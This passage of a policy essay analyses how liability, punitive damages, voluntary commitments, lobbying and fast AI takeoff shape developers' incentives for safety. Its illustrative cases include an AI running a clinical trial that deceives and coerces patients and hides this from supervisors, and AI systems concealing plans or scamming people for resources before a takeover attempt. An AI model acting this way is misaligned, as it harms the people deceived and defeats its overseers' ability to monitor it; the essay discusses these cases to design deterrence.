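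Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability handles this problem worse than negligence does. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model might cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose between three safety programmes, and the table shows what each would cost under strict liability.

| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Programme plus company's expected loss | Programme plus society's expected loss |
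|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

With Ramakrishnan's numbers, the company chooses the basic programme under strict liability, although the comprehensive one is far better for society. A negligence rule, which would let the company escape liability by taking reasonable care, would only partly solve this problem. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable, the company would choose it, because $50 million with no damages is cheaper than $60 million for the basic programme. If courts required the comprehensive programme, which costs $200 million, the company would still choose the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy.

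Liability can even make a company in financial trouble more reckless. Suppose a developer has already caused harm that it can't pay for, and the trial is years away. Bankruptcy is likely anyway, so another accident would cost its owners little, while a risky new model might earn enough to save the company. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection" and worries that a developer in financial distress would race even faster toward superhuman AI.

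### Weil's proposal

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. The company might be bankrupt, the courts might no longer function, or everyone might be dead. He therefore wants courts to charge the company for the risk of catastrophe earlier, when its system causes a smaller harm that the company can pay for.

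He first proposes strict liability. Courts or legislatures would treat training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals as abnormally dangerous, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

Someone must then draw a line between harms a company could pay for and harms it could not. Weil told AXRP in 2024 that the largest insurance policies seemed to be around $10 billion. He would set the line low at first and let a company raise it by proving that it could buy more insurance. Ordinary compensation would apply to harms below the line, and punitive damages would address the risk of harms above it.

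If the system then causes a smaller harm in a way that shows a catastrophe was possible, the jury estimates the risk that the company took when it trained or deployed the system. The victims share punitive damages equal to the expected value of that risk. Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, sets out the formula for each victim's share:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

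- S is the punitive damages that one victim receives.
- N is the expected harm too large for anyone to compensate, or its probability multiplied by its size.
- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation.
- CT is the total expected harm that the company could compensate.
- EP measures how strongly precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
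- EA is the average of this measure across all the compensable harms.

Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures 100 patients, who each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which makes N $2 billion. Each patient suffered one hundredth of the harm, and if precautions against each injury bear equally on the larger risk, EP / EA is 1:

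S = $2 billion × ($100,000 / $10 million) × 1 = $20 million

The company pays each patient $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000, for a total of $2.01 billion across all patients. Without punitive damages, it would have paid $10 million, about 0.5% of that total.

The last term matters when the injuries have different causes. Suppose the system deceived only 50 of the patients and injured the other 50 through an ordinary dosing error. If EP is 1 for the deceived patients and 0.2 for the others, the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient receives about $33.3 million in punitive damages and each of the others about $6.7 million. The total is still $2 billion, but more of it is now awarded for deception, which has more to do with a possible catastrophe than a dosing error does.

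### Hanson's earlier version

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed extra damages for near misses. He was concerned with "foom", an AI system's sudden growth in power until it escapes human control. He thought that for every such event there would be many similar cases that stopped short of disaster, for instance because the AI tried to hide its plans and failed. If owners had to pay more the closer a case came to disaster, they would also work harder to prevent an actual one.

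Hanson listed eight warning signs, including self-improvement by the AI and negligent monitoring by its owner. Damages would rise exponentially with the number of signs present. If each sign tripled the award, for example, three signs would multiply it by 27. Like Weil, he wanted strict liability.

In the clinical trial, a tenfold increase in the chance of catastrophe would multiply Weil's punitive damages by ten, but would change Hanson's only if it added a warning sign. Hanson wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries, but Weil told AXRP that the formula looked fairly arbitrary because it gave every sign equal weight and treated matters of degree as yes-or-no questions.

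But predictability matters when the aim is to change conduct before a trial, and a developer can plan more easily around a list of eight signs than around a jury's future estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Weil replies that juries need only be roughly right on average, because companies respond to the award they expect. He also accepts that a legislature could impose a simpler formula if someone found a good one.

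### Damages for harm that never happened

American law has no precedent for basing punitive damages on a catastrophe that did not occur. Courts usually require proof of malice or recklessness, and the US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution limits how far punitive damages may exceed compensation. In Weil's example, punitive damages are 200 times the compensation.

Weil proposes punitive damages wherever ordinary compensation deters too little, whether or not the company was malicious. Shavell and another economist, Mitchell Polinsky, made a similar argument decades earlier. Weil admits that courts did not follow them, and he doesn't expect courts to follow him either. He puts more hope in legislation, which could also warn companies in advance and so ease the constitutional problem. Judges might also take too long to develop the rule through lawsuits, especially in a fast takeoff.

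The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill in July 2026 that would make frontier developers strictly liable. The bill's stated aim is to make developers act before release. It would also stop them from forcing victims into private arbitration and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. But a model bill has no legal force until a legislature passes it, so developers have more reason to expect ordinary negligence claims than awards like those in Weil's example.

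### Estimating the risk

Weil suggests using tests of AI models to estimate N. For each route to catastrophe, experts would estimate the chance that the model was capable of following it and the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 5 percent and 2 percent and the harm would be $1 trillion, that route would add $1 billion to N. The sum would be a minimum estimate of N, because experts may miss some routes.

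The jury would have to judge the risk as a reasonable company should have seen it at the time. The accident shows that the system was flawed, but also that this particular failure was not catastrophic. Neither fact was known when the company deployed the system.

Dean Ball doubts that the necessary estimates exist, writing in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that there are no good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk, and often not even an agreed definition of it. He also thinks liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme losses.

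Weil's reply to the first point is partly persuasive. Any regulator that decides how strict to be must estimate the risk, at least implicitly, before seeing how the system fails. But a regulator can require a specific test without putting a dollar value on extinction, while the size of Weil's award depends directly on the estimate. If one expert puts the chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at one in a thousand, N is $1 million under the first estimate and $1 billion under the second.

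Ball's second point is harder to answer with damages alone. A developer that dismisses catastrophic risk will probably also dismiss the risk of a large damages award. Weil concedes this, naming Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as someone who did not believe in the risk. He would therefore require developers to buy insurance, so that a more cautious insurer would also have to assess the danger.

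### Removing the near misses and keeping the danger

A developer could also avoid punitive damages by eliminating the small accidents that lead to them. It might train its system never to deceive patients in a clinical trial without making it less likely to deceive people when the stakes are higher. Weil told AXRP that this worried him.

His formula offers some protection. If a precaution halves the small harms but leaves N unchanged, total punitive damages stay at N and the remaining victims receive larger shares. The developer can reduce these damages only by reducing the catastrophic risk. This protection disappears if the developer eliminates the small harms altogether, because then nobody can sue.

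A developer might also make accidents harder to detect or trace. Ramakrishnan argues that expected liability discourages companies from investigating and disclosing their own risks, since test results can later help victims prove their case. Expected liability can even favour publishing a model for anyone to download, which is more dangerous than providing it through the developer's own servers. Server logs may help victims prove that a hacker used the model, which is much harder to prove if the hacker downloaded it.

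Weil's standard partly guards against deliberate ignorance, because it includes what the company should have known. Ramakrishnan suggests higher damages for developers that fail to disclose harms or hire independent evaluators. Even so, he concludes that outsiders need legal power to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but by 2026 he thought they were emerging.

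### When near misses are rare

Weil concedes that his proposal works badly if a smaller, compensable harm is unlikely to occur before a catastrophe. If developers and their insurers are confident that no such harm will occur, they can rationally take too much risk.

The incentive weakens quickly as a near miss becomes less likely. For the company worth $100 billion, a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm makes N $10 billion. If a near miss is certain to come first, the company expects to pay $10 billion, and its incentives match society's. If the chance of a near miss is one in ten, the company expects to pay only $1 billion for the same award. A court could make up the difference by awarding $100 billion, but that is everything the company has. If the chance were one in a hundred, the court would have to award $1 trillion, as much as the harm itself, and the company would again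 be judgment-proof.

It is unclear which award Weil's formula would produce. He defines CT as expected harm. If a $10 million accident had a one in ten chance of happening, CT would be $1 million and the award would be ten times larger. But he also suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, which would leave the award at N.

Weil sees no strong reason to expect near misses to be rare. A system might attempt a takeover before it was capable of one, scamming people online to gather resources until someone shut it down. Another might care only about finishing its clinical trial and not mind being caught afterwards. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him for AXRP, raised the possibility that a very capable system would either behave well or do serious harm and get away with it. Weil replied that similar systems would probably still produce near misses, but said he did not know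 how likely each kind of failure was.

Deterrence depends more on how often a developer expects near misses than on how often they actually happen. A developer that expected none would see little reason to spend money on avoiding punitive damages, even if near misses were common.

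## The case that expected rules bring token measures, lobbying or haste

A company that expects a costly rule will look for the cheapest way to reduce that cost, and making its product safer is only one option. It may adopt a modest safety programme that makes a strict law seem unnecessary, release its product before the rule takes effect, or pay for political campaigns that could weaken the rule. A weak rule can sometimes leave a product less safe than no rule at all.

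### How little it takes to weaken support for a law

In the model by Maxwell and colleagues, people judge voluntary restraint by how much good it does them. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested how people judge it in practice. They surveyed 2,374 supporters of the Audubon Society (an American bird conservation group), 1,722 people who had signed a climate petition, and 1,708 US adults. They also surveyed two groups of government officials, most of them local, with 923 and 608 members.

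Participants first gave their opinion of strict environmental laws, such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then imagined that companies had taken voluntary steps and gave their opinion again. The researchers varied whether the whole industry or only half of it took part, and whether the steps were substantial or modest. For packaging, companies promised either at least 70 percent or at least 30 percent recycled content. For cars, the law would have required new models to reach 60 miles per gallon, and manufacturers promised either 50 or 40, which was close to what federal rules already required.

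The table shows how much each kind of programme changed activists' support for the law, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The ranges cover the three issues each person considered.

| Voluntary programme | Audubon supporters | Petition signers |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry, substantial steps | −20 to −21 | −17 to −19 |
| Whole industry, modest steps | −13 to −16 | −10 to −13 |
| Half the industry, substantial steps | −2 to −3 | −1 |
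| Half the industry, modest steps | −1 to −3 | 0 to +1 |

Modest programmes also made voters and officials less willing to support strict laws, and Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effects when every company joined. Part of the difference between whole-industry and half-industry programmes came from comparison, because many participants rated a half-industry programme just after a more impressive one. Among Audubon supporters, support for strict laws fell by 4 to 6 points when the first programme they considered on an issue covered half the industry.

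The wind turbine question shows why this should worry supporters of strict laws. The modest programme cut bird deaths by 25 percent across the whole industry, while the substantial one cut them by 60 percent at half the companies. If the two halves of the industry kill equal numbers of birds, the substantial programme cuts total deaths by 30 percent, more than the modest one. Yet across all the issues, modest industry-wide programmes reduced activists' support for a law several times as much as substantial programmes at half the companies did.

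An industry that wants to forestall a law gains more from getting every company to act than from asking much of each one. In simulations described by Stanford GSB, the side that wanted regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing. This fell to 16 percent when the whole industry took modest steps and to 4 percent when it took substantial ones. The modest steps therefore achieved about four fifths of the reduction that the substantial ones did.

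The experiments had no campaigners explaining that a promise was weak, and participants had to assume that companies would keep their word. Only about 9 percent of the invited officials took part in one survey and 6 percent in the other. The results show that token measures can weaken support for a law, but real campaigners criticizing those measures would probably make this harder.

### Why a company may hide what it can do

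Lyon and Maxwell argued in 2016 that a company may also avoid substantial measures because they would reveal how cheaply it can comply. If regulators can tailor requirements or enforcement to each company's costs, they will ask more of a company that has shown it can easily do more. This resembles the ratchet effect in Soviet planning, where planners raised a factory's target after it beat the old one.

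Suppose a regulator doesn't know whether a safety test costs a developer $5 million or $50 million per model. The regulator would require the test for all ten of the developer's models if it were cheap, but only for the most powerful one if it were expensive. If the test actually costs $5 million, the developer would pay $50 million in total under the strict rule and $5 million under the mild one. Voluntarily testing all ten models would give the regulator a reason to choose the strict rule, so the developer may prefer to test only one and let the regulator believe that testing is expensive.

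DuPont did the opposite when it offered to stop producing CFCs, because it expected to gain from a stricter rule that would hurt its rivals more. Reluctance is more likely when rivals could comply just as cheaply, or when the regulator sets a separate standard for each company. Lawmakers could reduce this reluctance by promising not to hold early restraint against a company, but companies may not believe the promise because a legislature can't easily bind its successors.

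Expected rules make a developer's public record harder to interpret, because a company that publishes weak safeguards may be unable to do better or may be hiding that it can.

### Rushing to act before the rule

A rule with a future starting date can speed up the activity it will restrict. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn called this the "green paradox" when he applied it to climate policy. Suppose an oil producer with a limited stock can make a profit of $100 on a barrel today or $105 next year. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the two are worth the same. If the government announces a tax of $20 a barrel starting next year, the later profit falls to $85, worth about $81 today, so the producer pumps more oil now. The extra supply lowers today's price until waiting is as attractive as selling, and people burn more oil in the meantime.

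If the tax leaves some oil in the ground for good, that benefit may outweigh the damage from increased emissions today. The same comparison applies to an AI rule that causes a rush of releases and then improves safety for years.

A similar calculation can lead a developer to release a model early. Suppose a developer could release a model today or test it for three more months. Waiting would cost $20 million in sales but prevent $30 million in accident losses, so the developer plans to wait. A legislature then passes a law that takes effect in two months, covers only models released after that date, and costs $40 million per model to comply with. Waiting would now cost $60 million and still save only $30 million, so the developer releases the model immediately, without the extra tests. If the law covered every model still in use, the developer would owe the $40 million either way and would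 wait as planned.

An expected rule therefore gives companies a reason to hurry only if it exempts what they do before the deadline. The EU's AI Act includes a partial exemption, giving general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. A limit on the size of training runs would create a similar incentive if it exempted runs already under way. The incentive to hurry may be strongest for models that anyone can download, because a developer can't recall the copies once a rule takes effect. Some American landowners likewise cut their timber early, before a species-protection rule could apply to it.

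In other ways, AI is a poor fit for the green paradox. An oil producer can hold back a barrel and sell it later, but a developer in a close race may already be training and releasing models as fast as it can, so it has little activity left to bring forward. It also can't get more chips quickly. An exempt model loses much of its value when better models replace it, and its successors will have to follow the rule. Before a law passes, companies don't know its starting date or exemptions. A rush is therefore most likely after lawmakers agree on the text and before the law takes effect, which is a disadvantage of the delayed statutes that Halfteck favoured.

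### Paying for a milder rule

Companies can also try to change the law. A developer benefits as much from reducing the chance of a binding rule through politics as through safety measures.

In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are American political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*, the backers planned to spend more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, and modelled the network on Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, writes that Fairshake builds up a large fund, supports allies in both parties and punishes candidates who oppose its preferred rules.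 This method also depends on expectation, since legislators may change their votes to avoid being targeted next.

Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, followed a few months later. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic itself gave millions to a related nonprofit on the condition that the money not go to elections. The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published after the vote in November 2026.

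| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Sledge counted $21.3 million of spending on him by the two networks, slightly less than the table's total. That was about 42 percent of the $50.7 million counted across all the primaries. Leading the Future got the result it wanted even though Public First outspent it by almost two to one, so the amount of spending alone cannot explain his defeat.

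Overall success rates are even weaker evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. In late June, Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies had got very little in return across 35 elections. Shortly before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $4.1 million on Senate candidate Darline Graham in South Carolina. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, put the sum at $4.8 million and attributed it to a closely linked super PAC.

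The campaign against Bores also cost the network money. Many OpenAI employees objected to it, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. The network also could not be sure that the winners it had backed would follow its wishes. It spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Even so, political money can be useful without winning many elections. A federal law has to pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so, as NDTV Profit notes, a determined opponent can stop or dilute a bill much more easily than supporters can pass one. This advantage helps less when an industry wants federal preemption. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a central dispute between the networks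 is whether a single national system should override state laws. If Congress does nothing, state laws remain in force, so opponents of those laws also need 60 votes.

This spending is good evidence that the donors took the regulatory threat seriously, but much weaker evidence that lobbying replaced safety work. Many donors are investors who don't build models, and developers can pay for both. Public First's spending also shows that some people in the industry will pay to make strict rules more likely. They may do so out of conviction or because they expect the rules to cost their rivals more.

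### When a weak rule makes a product less safe

If lobbying produces a weak rule, the rule may be worse than ineffective. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine.

The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The companies agree on how to share the revenue. The developer then chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist decides whether to make it safer. If either company withdraws, both earn nothing.

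In a simple version of the model, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

Developer's profit = δs − d²

Specialist's profit = (1 − δ)s − (s − d)²

Here d is the safety level the developer provides, s is the final level, and δ is the developer's share of the revenue. If the two companies share revenue equally, each gains 0.5 from an extra unit of safety. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than it gains, so the final level is 0.5.

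Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.4, a safety level the product already exceeds, and requires nothing of the developer. The developer knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 even if the developer does nothing, so it cuts its own safety effort to zero. The specialist does only what the rule demands, and the product becomes 20 percent less safe. The table shows the results for this rule and for one that covers both companies.

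| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Minimum of 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The rule backfires if it applies only to the specialist and sets a minimum that is below the level the companies would have reached without it, but high enough for the developer to save more on safety than it loses in revenue. In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. Laufer and colleagues prove that some such minimum exists whenever both companies receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way.

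The developer earns more under the weak rule while the specialist pays for safety. Developers therefore have a reason to lobby for rules on the use of AI instead of rules on the AI models themselves. When the theoretical model includes performance as well as safety, the developer responds to a rule that applies only to the specialist by investing only in performance.

But in the case shown in the table's last row, companies have a reason to want regulation. The developer and the specialist would both earn more if both did more for safety, but the specialist would be tempted to save money once the developer had done its part. A rule that binds both prevents this. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why some companies openly ask for regulation. Their result is therefore an argument against weak rules that cover only specialists, and developers can't use it to justify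 opposing a strong rule that also covers them.

### A different model of the same market

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, found no such backfire. He modelled one developer that sells access to its AI model to several competing companies. The developer invests in safety, then bargains with each customer over the fee. The customers add their own safety work and compete for consumers. They suffer the direct losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or penalties, but will pay the developer more for a safer model.

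Suppose each customer wants a total safety effort of 100 units. The customer adds 70 if the developer contributes 30, but only 50 if the developer contributes 50. A legal minimum of 80 changes nothing, because customers already exceed it. With a minimum of 120, customers must raise the total to that level, and the developer invests at least as much as before.

The models differ mainly in what happens when the developer does less. In Laufer and colleagues' example, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the developer has done, unless a rule forces it to add more. A weak rule therefore lets the developer cut its effort without losing as much revenue. In Tsoy's model, customers make up the shortfall even without a rule, up to the level they want. The timing of the bargain probably matters too. Tsoy's developer negotiates its fee after investing, so it receives part of what its work saves the customers.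 Laufer and colleagues' developer agrees on its share in advance.

Tsoy still finds that a developer may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making every customer's product safer. Larger fines for accidents raise total investment in his model, which supports the argument for liability. Very strict rules may reduce profits so much that customers stop using the model or the developer leaves the market.

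Both papers are theoretical, and neither settles how frontier developers would behave. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks, covering only smaller failures that would become rarer with more safety data. A hotel chain can notice when its chatbot gives bad legal advice and pay for a better one, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a model that helps a stranger build a weapon. For such risks, the assumption that customers will pay for the missing protection is hard to defend.

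### The case for modest steps

Defenders of voluntary measures can reply that if the strict law would have failed anyway, companies that cut bird deaths by 25 percent have done some good without preventing anything better. The experiments measured support for laws, which is only one factor in whether they pass.

Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, also accept that the savings from avoiding a law can make it beneficial to replace public measures with private ones. But they warn that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation, and that they depend on companies making a genuine effort.

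Defenders can also reply by pointing to the importance of participation. Programmes that covered only half the industry barely reduced activists' support for a law, so a few careful AI developers can probably adopt safeguards without doing much to forestall one. A weak promise that every developer signs is the greater danger. Caring about participation also makes more sense for AI than it did for wind turbines, because one careless developer could cause a disaster that the others had worked to prevent.

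Voluntary measures had not reassured American voters by November 2026. Two thirds said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit. Support for regulation might have been stronger without the industry's promises, but they had not removed the political threat.

The harder objection is that modest voluntary steps can delay regulation. Egorov and Harstad (2017), in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. If a law on plastic packaging is postponed by two years, lawmakers can still pass much the same law later. If an AI law is postponed by two years, developers might build far more dangerous models in the meantime, and the law might no longer be adequate.

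## The case that a fast takeoff outruns the penalty

A two-year delay in passing an AI law or a delay in punishing a company that breaks it matters more if AI is improving quickly. Someone has to notice the violation, investigate it and win in court, which can take years. A developer that expects a fast takeoff within that time expects that many penalties will never be imposed. Others might come after AI has changed the world so much that a fine no longer matters. The developer therefore has less reason to fear a penalty today, even if the law is certain to pass.

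Weil accepts this point about lawsuits. In a hard (fast) takeoff, he expects the first liability cases to come too late "to work their way through the courts". Besides leading to damages, early cases show other companies what courts will punish. Without them, developers would lack the expectation of liability that Weil relies on to slow them down.

A milder version of the problem, which Friedman (2025) calls the pacing problem in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, can arise even without a takeoff. AI develops much faster than legislatures and agencies can respond, so a rule may be out of date by the time it applies. For instance, a rule that covered only models above a certain size would miss smaller models that became dangerous through better design. Lawmakers can update such a rule if they have time, but they may not have enough in a fast takeoff.

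### Adding takeoff to the calculation

The earlier formula for the expected cost of a penalty had four terms. A fifth can represent the chance that enforcement still works when the penalty is due:

Expected present cost = (chance that the rule is enacted and enforced) × (chance of being caught) × (penalty) × e^(−rT) × e^(−hT)

Here r is the discount rate, T is the enforcement lag in years, and h is the yearly rate at which the developer expects takeoff to make enforcement moot. An h of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of that happening in the first year and 78 percent within three years.

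In the earlier example, a company faced a $1 billion penalty after three years, with a 0.5 chance of enactment and enforcement and a 0.8 chance of being caught. The threat was worth $296 million. If h is 0.5, the new term is e^(−1.5), or about 0.223, and the threat falls to about $66 million. Even if enactment and enforcement were certain, it would be worth only $132 million, less than half of what it would be worth to a company that expected no takeoff and saw a 0.5 chance of enactment and enforcement.

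The table shows the result for other values, with everything else unchanged. The rates of 0.02 and 0.35 roughly match a slow and a fast forecast discussed below.

| Takeoff rate (h) | Penalty after 3 months | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $390 million | $362 million | $296 million | $220 million |
| 0.02 | $388 million | $355 million | $279 million | $195 million |
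| 0.35 | $357 million | $255 million | $104 million | $27 million |
| 0.5 | $344 million | $220 million | $66 million | $11 million |

Without the takeoff term, the chance of enactment mattered more than the delay, but with it, the delay matters more for a company with an h of 0.5. Doubling the delay from three years to six removes five sixths of the threat, while halving the chance of enactment removes only half. Lawmakers who wanted to influence this company would do better to speed up penalties than to make them more certain.

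The three-year enforcement lag is an assumption, because the laws on frontier AI are too new for any court or agency to have published a typical figure. The result is very sensitive to this assumption.

### What the calculation assumes

The developer's own belief determines h, and that belief may be wrong. A developer that doesn't expect a takeoff can therefore be deterred even if the penalty will never arrive. One that does expect a takeoff may not be deterred, even by a penalty that is certain to arrive.

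The formula also treats h as independent of what the developer does. A developer at the frontier might think that its own research will bring takeoff closer. By working faster, it would then also reduce the chance of ever paying the penalty, so it would have even less reason to slow down than the formula implies. (It might also hope to escape the law by winning the race, which is a separate argument.)

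Another assumption is that takeoff ends enforcement completely. Human extinction would end it, but a takeoff that left people in charge might not. Regulators could use AI to investigate faster, and a developer that had grown much richer could pay larger damages. If a penalty kept half its value after takeoff, the threat in the example would be worth $181 million instead of $66 million. Rapid progress could also frighten lawmakers into acting, which would raise the chance of enactment as h rises.

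The formula leaves out what the developer gains by taking the risk. If takeoff made money meaningless, it would wipe out late profits as well as late fines. A developer that skips a $100 million test saves the money immediately, so the argument applies to it in full. The argument applies much less to a developer that releases a risky model for profits over the next ten years, because that developer can dismiss the fines and still count on the profits only if it believes courts will stop working while markets continue to function.

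### The last-period problem

People often behave well because they have something to lose later, such as a good reputation or a well-paid job. If they expect to lose it anyway, threatening to take it away does little to deter them. Law and economics scholars call this the last-period problem.

Jennifer Arlen and William Carney used the idea in 1992 to explain why managers mislead investors. They argued, according to the summary in Langevoort's *Capping Damages for Open-Market Securities Fraud* (1996), that most such frauds begin when managers fear losing their jobs over bad news about the business and lie to buy time in case things improve. Making the company pay damages does little to stop them. Such damages normally deter misconduct because companies can discipline their managers through pay, promotion and dismissal, but these managers already expect to be dismissed. Arlen and Carney supported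 their argument with a sample of recent class actions.

A developer that expects takeoff is in a similar position if it thinks fines, lawsuits and reputations will soon stop mattering. But the managers in these frauds expected to lose almost everything, while a developer may expect takeoff to make it richer than ever, which would give it more to lose if courts survive.

Langevoort agreed with most of the argument but thought it went too far, writing that "less does not mean nil". Managers often survive a bad year, and some survive a bankruptcy reorganisation. Because they can't be sure the end has come, they still care somewhat about what happens afterwards. In his view, such a manager is more likely to misjudge the company's interests in a self-serving way than to disregard them deliberately.

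The same could happen at an AI company. Executives who expect a takeoff might persuade themselves that a test is unnecessary or that a rule doesn't cover their model, even if few would say that a law doesn't matter because the world is about to change. Expecting a takeoff would then weaken deterrence without anyone doing the calculation above, although the evidence for this comes from securities fraud, not AI.

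### Does expecting transformative AI raise the discount rate?

A company that discounts the future more heavily also cares less about a late penalty. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expecting transformative AI should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. They consider two cases: AI that obeys human values and raises world economic growth above 30 percent a year, and AI that causes human extinction.

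In the first case, people expect to be much richer later, so an extra dollar will be worth less to them then than it is now (*Pricing Transformative AI*, 2025). They therefore want to borrow more and save less. In the second case, they have no reason to save for a future they won't live to see. In both cases, interest rates have to rise before anyone is willing to lend.

Chow and colleagues begin with a standard equation called the Ramsey rule:

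r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how strongly people prefer the present for its own sake, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ is how willing people are to shift consumption between years. If ρ is 1 percent and σ is 1, growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A risk of extinction raises ρ.

If the company in the example used a discount rate of 31 percent instead of 10 percent, the threat would fall from $296 million to $158 million, even without the takeoff term. Adding an h of 0.5 would reduce it further, to $35 million. But if h already includes the risk of extinction, including that risk in the discount rate as well would count it twice.

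This supports the takeoff argument less than it seems to. Chow and colleagues describe economy-wide interest rates, which depend on what investors believe, not the rate one company should use. If investors don't expect transformative AI soon, a developer that does can still borrow at ordinary rates. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Either way, corporate lenders were not yet discounting the future as the theory says people who expect transformative AI soon should.

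The theory is also in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves note that rates might not rise if AI kept producing new goods that people wanted to buy, because money would then stay valuable however rich they became. The economist Caleb Maresca goes further in a 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6 to over 20 percent.

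Maresca's result could even strengthen deterrence. If a company treated a future fine as a fixed debt and discounted it at a rate near zero, the threat in the example would have a present value of almost $400 million before the takeoff term is applied. The company would discount its risky future profits much more heavily.

### Legal dates and forecasts

When a law takes effect partly determines how much a fast takeoff weakens it. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and the state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit in November 2026. The act will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires such reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027, and its independent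 audits begin in 2028.

EU rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, will start on December 2, 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products will start on August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Forecasts of automated AI research vary much more than the legal dates. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that if current trends continued, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI system building its own successor without human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and 60 percent by the end of 2028. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

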